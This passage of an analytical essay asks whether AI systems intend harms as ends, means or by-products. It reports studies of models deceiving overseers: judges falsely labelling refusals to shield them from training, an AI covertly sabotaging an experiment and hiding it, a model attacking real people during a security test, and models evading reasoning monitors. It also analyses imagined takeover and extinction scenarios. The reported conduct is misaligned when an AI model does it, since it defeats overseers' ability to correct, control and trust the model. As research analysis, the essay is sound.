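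Some doubts remain. Much of the text in the documents was about honesty, and both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them. This cannot explain the difference between the copies, since both had read about honesty, but it shows that the documents changed more than one belief. The evidence that the difference grows during training comes from a single training run. If the method found no difference in a new model, we would not know whether the model was indifferent to the grader or had failed to recall the documents.

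The experiment shows that the late version often broke its promise for the grader's approval, but not whether approval was an end or a means. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. To separate these, we could train a model to believe that the grader still gives scores but that nobody will ever use them. If the model kept pleasing the grader, approval would look like an end, although the model might only be acting out of habit.

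The experiment also doesn't show why the model misled the supervisor. The supervisor's false belief might be a means of continuing the task, or a by-product of saying whatever the task required. To find out, we would need a version in which the supervisor knows that the promise is worthless but lets the model continue anyway.

### False labels that protect a refusal

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a means in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the 2025 study. They used models as judges, a job that AI companies increasingly give them. Each judge read a record of another model's work and gave a verdict on whether that model had followed its operator's instructions.

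In all 18 records, the other model had refused on ethical grounds to help the operator with experiments meant to distress AI systems or with the surveillance of citizens. "Non-compliant" was therefore always the correct label. The researchers kept the records the same and varied only one sentence, about how the developer would use the labels. Each judge gave 90 answers to each version. The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models gave the false label.

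| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In the first version, the correct label would help teach future models not to refuse, and a false label would prevent this. In the second, a false label would help teach them not to refuse. The judges gave far fewer false labels in the second version, which is strong evidence that they had given false labels in the first to protect the refusals.

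Reversing the consequence removes the benefit of lying and also makes lying harm what it would otherwise protect. A third version of the prompt, which gave no consequence, is closer to the removal version of the test. Mythos Preview gave the false label 27.8% of the time in this version, so removing the benefit accounted for about 58 points of the 69-point fall. The prompt still told the judge that it was part of a training system, so the judge may have inferred what the labels were for.

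The judges may instead have been protesting. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in one run that the whole framing was designed to manipulate its training. But a judge that objected to any talk of training should have protested in the reversed version too. Another possibility is that the judges understood "compliant" differently. Some argued that a model which refuses a harmful request is complying with a higher rule. When Lynch and colleagues defined the labels more strictly, Mythos Preview's false labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of runs it gave no usable label, mostly because it refused to choose.

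The researchers then went back to the original definition and let the judges decline to label a record. This tests whether a judge still gives a false label when it can avoid the harmful one by declining. Mythos Preview's false labels fell to 4.4%, so most of them had been a means that the model could do without. Opus 4.8 still gave a false label in 16.7% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. Perhaps they treated a false label as better protection for the refusals than no label. Offering the option to decline also signalled to the judges that declining was acceptable, which may explain part of the fall.

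Models from other developers gave far fewer false labels in the first version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This does not show that they are more honest judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose records about matters that Claude models tend to care about and searched less hard for subjects that might influence the others.

The effect also appeared in longer tasks. The researchers had models carry out a full audit of another model before labelling it, and ran each version ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a false label in all ten runs when doing so would protect the refusal, and in none when the consequence was reversed.

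### Newer models and evaluation awareness

The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has achieved a perfect score on the original tests, meaning that it never blackmails anyone. If a model's blackmail rate is zero both with and without a threat, the difference is also zero, and we cannot tell whether the model has lost the goal or only learned not to pursue it in this situation.

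Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test. However, it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. They warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it elsewhere. Other methods worked better, such as training a model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas.

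Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt a good score. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that models in the 2025 study blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real. This is evidence against the idea that they were only playing along with a fiction. But the researchers did not control which runs the models treated as real, and whatever made the scenario seem real in some runs might also have made blackmail more likely.

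In a more controlled experiment reported by Lynch and colleagues, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness raised its rate of blackmail in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, though most of it did not, unless the suppression was incomplete.

Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. In another of their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In 12 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that its suspicion affected what it did.

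A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results of the counterfactual test. If the model recognises both versions as tests and behaves well in both, we will miss an intention that it would act on elsewhere. If it recognises only one as a test, we will see a difference that has nothing to do with what the harm would achieve. Researchers should therefore measure the model's suspicion in each version, as well as the harm.

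Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both investigated after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

### Written reasoning as a record of deliberation

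Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be searched for a model's purpose, as Kamm would search minutes for an agent's purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not remain available.

Written reasoning can contain the evidence needed to apply the counterfactual test. Before Gemini sabotaged the experiment, it considered cancelling the job openly. It rejected this because the team would notice and restart the job, and wrote that it had to "intervene subtly". It then found a way to make the training program load a file of zeros, and left this out of its report. Gemini compared the options by whether they would stop the experiment and chose secrecy because acting openly would fail, so the team's ignorance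 was a means to that end.

A model's silence about a harm is much weaker evidence of what it intended. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors and never mentioned that this might be fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused. In the first run, it may have overlooked the harm, or noticed it and carried on without mentioning it. Even if it noticed, the investors' loss could have been a by-product of doing what the founder asked.

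Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran two versions of o3 on scenarios designed to test whether models aim to please graders. The models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Someone who read only what the models wrote would have missed some of these actions.

A model can also write down a reason that does not explain what it did. In a July 2026 security test, Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting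 the code. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. If these statements were a true record of its deliberation, they would imply that it did not foresee harm to anyone. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

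So its decision to attack often did not depend on a belief that nobody real would suffer. This does not mean that it was aiming at harm. It attacked whether or not it would have said that the attack was harmful, as we would expect if the harm was a by-product. The pressure on the maintainer, however, was a means of getting the code accepted, even if any harm to him was not.

We can therefore treat a model's written reason for an action as a hypothesis and test it. For example, a model may write that it is hiding a change because the team would reverse it. If the model still hides the change after we tell it that the team cannot reverse it, the reason it gave was at best part of the explanation.

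### Reasoning that nobody can read

Models used to need written reasoning to manage complicated plans. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* made this point in 2025 and warned that this need might not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

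凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

Deciding to kill someone because he is about to shut down a factory takes far less than 40 minutes of thought. A model with this ability could work out, without writing anything down, that a death would be useful. The figure comes from mathematical problems, so it does not measure how well the model can plan in other areas without writing. But investigators can no longer assume that a simple plan to harm someone would appear in the text.

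AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

A written plan that matches what a model then does is therefore still good evidence of intention, but the lack of one is becoming less informative. Researchers face a similar problem when they use written reasoning to decide which examples of deception are genuine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that they will then count every case of unwritten deception as honest, and may build a detector that recognises only deception that a model has already put into words.

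### What evidence from inside a model could add

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes as it works. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple program that learns to recognise a concept from these numbers. Højmark and colleagues report results from this kind of analysis in 2026 system cards, which developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

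A probe might show that a model represented someone's death while choosing an action, but this would establish only that the model foresaw the death. A system that causes a death as a by-product can also foresee it. To show that the death was a means, we have to find out whether the model's choice depended on it.

Researchers can apply the counterfactual test to a language model by changing its internal activity directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives an example that does not involve harm. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward during training. The representation was therefore influencing the model's behaviour.

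Researchers could in principle use the same method to apply the removal version of the test to a killing. They would weaken the model's expectation that people will die, leave its other expectations alone, and see whether it still opened the valve. The prompt would stay the same, so the model would get no new instruction from it and no added hint that the situation was a test. Researchers could then check whether the deaths were a means or an end by leaving the expectation of deaths in place and weakening only the expectation that the deaths would keep the works running.

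This would work only if researchers could change one expectation without disturbing others. If they also weakened the model's understanding of what the valve did, the model might leave the valve shut because it was confused. They would need to weaken unrelated concepts by a similar amount and check that this had less effect. They would also need to know how the model divides up the possible effects, since it might not represent "dead" and "unable to shut down the works" as separate concepts.

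The model may also have nothing inside it that corresponds neatly to an intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. A language model might likewise choose harmful means whenever they are useful, without any common internal sign that a probe could detect.

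Finally, researchers would have to check any such method on cases where they already knew the model's aim, and they have few of these. They can train a model to have a particular aim, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three test models, but a little extra training may produce only a superficial habit. A method that recognised the habit might still fail on an aim that a model had acquired over months of ordinary training.

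## Applying the test to imagined AI catastrophes

Several writers have described AI systems that wipe out humanity, and we can apply the counterfactual test to their descriptions. Many of these come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they don't think it would have to be malicious. They expect it to pursue strange goals of its own and use the world's resources to achieve them.

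MIRI's *The Problem* gives three reasons why people would die. A superintelligence could use the matter and energy that people depend on, including their bodies. It could remove people as rivals for control. Its industry could also make the Earth uninhabitable. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already argued that such a system might treat people as both threats and resources.

We apply the removal version to these stories by imagining that everyone survives, and the guarantee version by imagining that an incurable disease is about to kill everyone whatever the AI does.

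### Heat and industrial waste

MIRI imagines an AI that builds self-replicating machinery so quickly that heat and waste products make the Earth uninhabitable within months. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) explains that the heat would come from computers, which give off waste heat in proportion to the scale and speed of their computation.

Suppose that the machines still heat the Earth, but everyone lives in cooled shelters that use none of the AI's resources. The AI would still build the machines. It would also build them if a disease were about to kill everyone, because the disease would not produce any machines. The deaths are therefore a by-product. The heat is also a by-product, since the AI would be just as willing to build its computers if they ran cold.

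Redwood Research describes how an AI with a very slight concern for people might still boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. An AI that let everyone die to avoid such a short delay would care almost nothing for people, but it would not be trying to kill them.

The deaths could be a means if the AI had a choice of designs. Suppose it can build either of two kinds of factory that cost the same and produce the same amount, but only one gives off enough heat to kill people. If it chooses the hotter factory because people would otherwise get in its way, it is using the heat to kill them.

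In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that explosive industrial growth would kill people passively and incidentally, because people would fight back. If an AI killed them to protect its factories, their deaths would be a means, even though the AI's goal had not changed.

### Bodies as material

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. The remark implies that killing people is not the AI's end, but it leaves open whether their deaths are a means or a by-product.

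Suppose the AI takes people apart and builds something out of the material. If a disease were about to kill everyone, the AI would still have to take the bodies apart, so the deaths alone would not give it what it needed. If something else were about to break the bodies down into usable material, the AI would have no reason to do so itself. Dismantling people is therefore a means. Whether killing them is also a means depends on how we resolve the closeness problem. On the narrow view it is not, because the AI needs only the material. On FitzPatrick's criterion, dismantling a person constitutes killing them, so the AI intends the deaths too.

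It is less clear that an AI would want people's bodies. Eight billion people weighing 60 kg each have a total mass of about 480 billion kg, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Redwood Research mentions that an AI might disassemble the whole planet. Such an AI might take people apart only because they were on the ground it wanted.

We could offer the AI two pieces of ground that differ only in that people are standing on one of them. If it preferred the occupied ground for the extra material in their bodies, the bodies would be a means. If it had no preference, their destruction would be a by-product of taking the ground. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that it would slightly prefer the occupied ground. He argues that an indifferent AI would harvest any source that yielded more energy than it took to harvest, however small the source was compared with the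 sun. We would miss this preference if we asked only whether the AI would still dismantle an empty planet.

An AI might also kill people for some other reason and then use their bodies. MIRI compares people with horses, some of which were made into glue after cars replaced them. An owner might have had a horse killed to save on feed and then sold the carcass. The value of the glue would explain why he sold the carcass, but not why he had the horse killed.

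### Land and sunlight

AI Frontiers also repeats a comparison with orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will, yet people destroy their habitat because they want the land. An AI might similarly cover farmland with solar panels and data centres, and leave people to starve.

The AI would still take the farmland if people could get enough food elsewhere, or if a disease were about to kill everyone, because it would still need somewhere to put its panels. The starvation is therefore a by-product, but taking the land is a means, since the AI could not build without it. Similarly, a burglar who steals a coat on a winter night intends to take the coat but need not intend its owner to freeze.

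The same reasoning applies to sunlight. Soares points out that the Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the sun in a shell of solar collectors. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, expects that the AI would refuse to leave a gap for us, even though the gap would let through only about 0.000000045% of the sun's light. He compares asking for the gap to asking someone with $170 billion for $77.

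An AI that refused might only want the last bit of sunlight, so its refusal would not show that it wanted people to freeze. But suppose someone offered it twice as much energy from another source in return for leaving the gap, at no extra trouble or risk. An AI that wanted only energy would accept. If the AI still refused, we would have to look for another reason, such as a wish to leave the Earth dark.

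The AI could also starve people before it takes the land. Suppose people live there and refuse to leave, so the AI blocks their food supplies until they die and then builds on the land. If a disease were about to kill them, the AI would not need the blockade. In this case, the AI starves people as a means of getting the land.

### People who might interfere

An AI might also kill people because they could get in its way. MIRI points out that people could threaten a superintelligence by building another one with different goals, and Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* argues that almost any AI would find it useful to make sure nobody could turn it off. If a disease were about to kill everyone, the AI would not need to attack. If everyone survived an attack, it would have failed only if they could still interfere, for example by building a rival. If killing people is the only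 way to stop them from interfering, their deaths are a means. If restraining them would work just as well, the AI needs only to make them unable to act, and on the narrow view their deaths are a by-product of the method it chooses. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt to build a rival. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that even several superintelligent AI police per person would take less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If so, an AI with even a slight reason to keep people alive would probably restrain them instead.

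### A system that values death or suffering

An AI that valued human deaths for their own sake would be like the end system at the chemical plant, so the deaths would be its end.

An AI that valued human suffering would be different, because dead people do not suffer. Suppose it mistreats people so badly that they die. If they could survive the mistreatment, the AI would carry on, and they would suffer for longer. If a disease were about to kill everyone, the AI would lose what it valued, so it might even look for a cure. Suffering is its end, and the deaths are a by-product it would rather avoid.

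Redwood Research estimates about a 4% chance that an AI takeover would lead to extinction because the AIs wanted people dead. It suggests that this motive might come from training, in which people feature prominently. It also mentions that someone might harm people to carry out a threat. If an AI carried out a threat to torture people so that others would take its next threat seriously, the victims' suffering would be a means, however cruel the AI seemed.

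An AI might also destroy people while trying to preserve them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical AI that keeps a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes. The page compares this to conservationists who would remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. Redwood Research counts such editing as death if it turns people into someone extremely different without their informed consent. On that definition, the deaths consist of the editing, so we cannot imagine the editing without them. The AI intends to change people, and whether it also intends to kill them depends on whether we accept the definition.

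The following table gives the verdict for each story, assuming that the AI has no reasons for acting other than those described.

| Story | What happens to the plan if no one dies? | What if the deaths are guaranteed? | Verdict on the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry overheats the Earth | It still works | The AI still has to build | By-product |
| The AI uses bodies as material | It still works, if the AI gets the material | The AI still has to dismantle the bodies | Depends on the closeness problem; the dismantling is a means |
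| The AI takes land and people starve | It still works | The AI still has to take the land | By-product; taking the land is a means |
| The AI starves people to clear the land | It fails, because the people stay | The AI does not need the blockade | Means |
| People might interfere | It fails if they can still interfere | The AI does not need to attack | Means if the plan needs them dead |
| The AI values deaths | It has no point | The AI does not need to attack | End |
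| The AI values suffering | It works better | The AI loses its victims | By-product; the suffering is an end |

### When the story leaves too much out

Many descriptions of AI catastrophes lack the detail the test needs. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that AI consumes the Earth for resources, "wiping out humanity in the process". People might die because the AI dismantled them, took their land, overheated the planet or killed them when they resisted. Until we know which, we cannot tell whether their deaths are a means or a by-product.

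The atoms remark has the same problem. An AI might take atoms from power stations and water pipes long before it took any from people. People would then die from losing power and water, and the AI might use their bodies later or not at all. In that version, we can classify the deaths as a by-product without solving the closeness problem.

Some writers seem to settle the question by calling the deaths a side effect. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book's premise is that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect. *Book review*, a discussion of the book, says the AI's intent is "largely irrelevant" because killing us is a side effect.

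But *Book review* also says that people might set off nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence. If the AI killed people to prevent this, their deaths would be a means. "Side effect" in these discussions seems to cover any harm that the AI does not want for its own sake, including means as well as by-products. The difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because people would die either way, but someone trying to work out what the AI was aiming at has to check whether a "side effect" was a means or a by-product.

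A story can also give an AI more than one sufficient reason to kill people. Soares thinks the biosphere's energy would give an indifferent AI enough reason to destroy us, and that the danger of a rival AI would give it another. Suppose one operation would burn the biosphere for fuel and kill everyone who could build a rival, and either result alone would be worth the effort. Like the bomber with two sufficient purposes, the AI would go ahead even if it expected only one of the results, so we have to test the fuel and the deaths together.

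Whether deaths count as a means can also depend on when the AI expects them to happen. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. Suppose an AI needs people to make its computer chips for ten more years, and plans to kill them after that so they cannot switch it off. If a disease were going to kill everyone this year, the AI would try to stop it. If the disease were going to strike in ten years, the AI could let it kill them. The deaths are therefore a means only if they come late enough.

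### Several kinds of harm in one catastrophe

A single catastrophe can include harms of all three kinds. Suppose an AI values industrial output and, because of its training, also wants the people who trained it dead. It first kills the soldiers and engineers who could shut it down. It then builds factories that overheat the planet and kill almost everyone else. The trainers survive in a shelter, where they can do nothing to stop it, but it makes the effort to kill them too.

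The AI kills the soldiers and engineers as a means, most people as a by-product, and the trainers as an end. We have to apply the test to each group separately. If we treated all the deaths as one effect, the AI would wrongly seem to have intended billions of deaths, because with no deaths at all, the soldiers would shut it down and its plan would fail. But if the people who died from the heat had survived in cooled shelters, unable to interfere, the AI would have carried on just the same.

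Redwood Research's forecast also mixes the three kinds of harm. Redwood Research estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion after an AI takeover would cause human extinction, and about a 5% chance that the takeover itself would do so if the expansion did not. The industrial expansion category includes deaths that would be by-products, but also the killing of people because they are mildly in the way, which would be a means. The estimates therefore don't directly show how much of the risk comes from means and how much from by-products.

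Paul Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the world's resources. An AI might therefore wreck the climate while rushing to beat its rivals. It would be fighting the war on purpose, but human deaths from the heat would be a by-product unless they helped it win.

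### Disasters that no one planned

The counterfactual test needs an agent whose choice we can work out again after changing the situation, but some imagined disasters come from many systems with no common plan. Redwood Research considers an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate, in which any AI that tried to keep people alive might lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

Suppose 1,000 AIs each run a group of factories, and the Earth becomes uninhabitable if more than 600 groups are operating. If one AI shuts its factories down, 999 groups keep running and everyone still dies. Each AI can therefore correctly believe that its decision makes no difference to whether people live. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an AI with this belief cannot intend to cause the deaths. Even an AI that cared about people might keep its factories running, because stopping would not save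 anyone.

We can still ask why each AI runs its factories, and perhaps every one of them does so for the output. But we can't use the test to tell whether the disaster as a whole was intended, because there is no single choice to recalculate and no set of values to base the calculation on. We could invent an agent called "the AI economy" and ask what it would have done if nobody had died, but we would have to make up both its goals and its decision.

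The test can still apply when a catastrophe involves many systems, since they can share a plan. *Book review* recounts the extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which instances of an AI called Sable work together to gather resources for a further goal. If they would all change course once they could reach that goal another way, we can treat them as one agent and apply the test as usual. If someone started a race between systems because they expected it to kill people, we could also test that person's plan, even though none of the systems was aiming at the deaths.

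### Does the verdict only repeat the story?

One might object that we learn nothing from applying the test to any of these stories, because the storyteller has already decided what the AI wants. If Yudkowsky stipulates that his AI wants atoms and hates nobody, we already know that it does not kill people for the sake of killing them.

The objection is mostly right about ends. Anyone who says that an AI kills people because it values human deaths for their own sake has already classified those deaths as an end. The test can only check whether the rest of the story is consistent with this.

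The objection is wrong about means and by-products. An AI that takes farmland and leaves people to starve can have the same values as an AI that starves people to clear the land, since both want the land and neither cares about people. They can also predict the same number of deaths. The deaths are a by-product in the first case because people starve after losing the land, and a means in the second because the AI cannot have the land until they have starved. The storyteller stipulates the values, but whether the deaths are a means or a by-product depends on both the values and the causal structure. The means and by-product systems at the chemical plant also had the same utility and differed only in whether output depended on the deaths.

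For the same reason, a storyteller can misdescribe her own story. She may call the deaths a side effect, then mention that the AI killed people because they would have built a rival AI. She may assume that an AI which values suffering must also want its victims dead. Or she may begin with factories that kill people incidentally and add, as Levin would, that people fight back and the AI kills them to protect the factories. Some of the deaths then become a means rather than a by-product, even though the AI's values haven't changed. We can use the test to find all of these mistakes from only what she has told us.

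The storyteller also chooses the causal structure, so in a sense the verdict contains nothing she did not put there, just as a theorem contains nothing beyond its axioms. But people who accept a set of axioms often fail to see what follows from them. And if the story is meant as a forecast, its causal structure has to fit the facts. Computation gives off heat, and whether an AI could run its supply chain without people is a factual question. If she gets such facts wrong, we can correct them and apply the test again without changing the AI's values.

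The objection is right only in that each verdict is conditional. If an AI had certain values and faced a certain situation, the people it killed would die as a by-product. That is not evidence that anyone will build such an AI, even if ten stories lead to the same verdict.

The objection is also stronger when a story gives few details. One reader of the atoms remark may picture an AI dismantling people, while another pictures it stripping power stations. They will reach different verdicts because each has supplied a different detail. Distinguishing an end from a means can require even more invention, because the storyteller may have to decide what the AI would do in a situation that never arises in the story.
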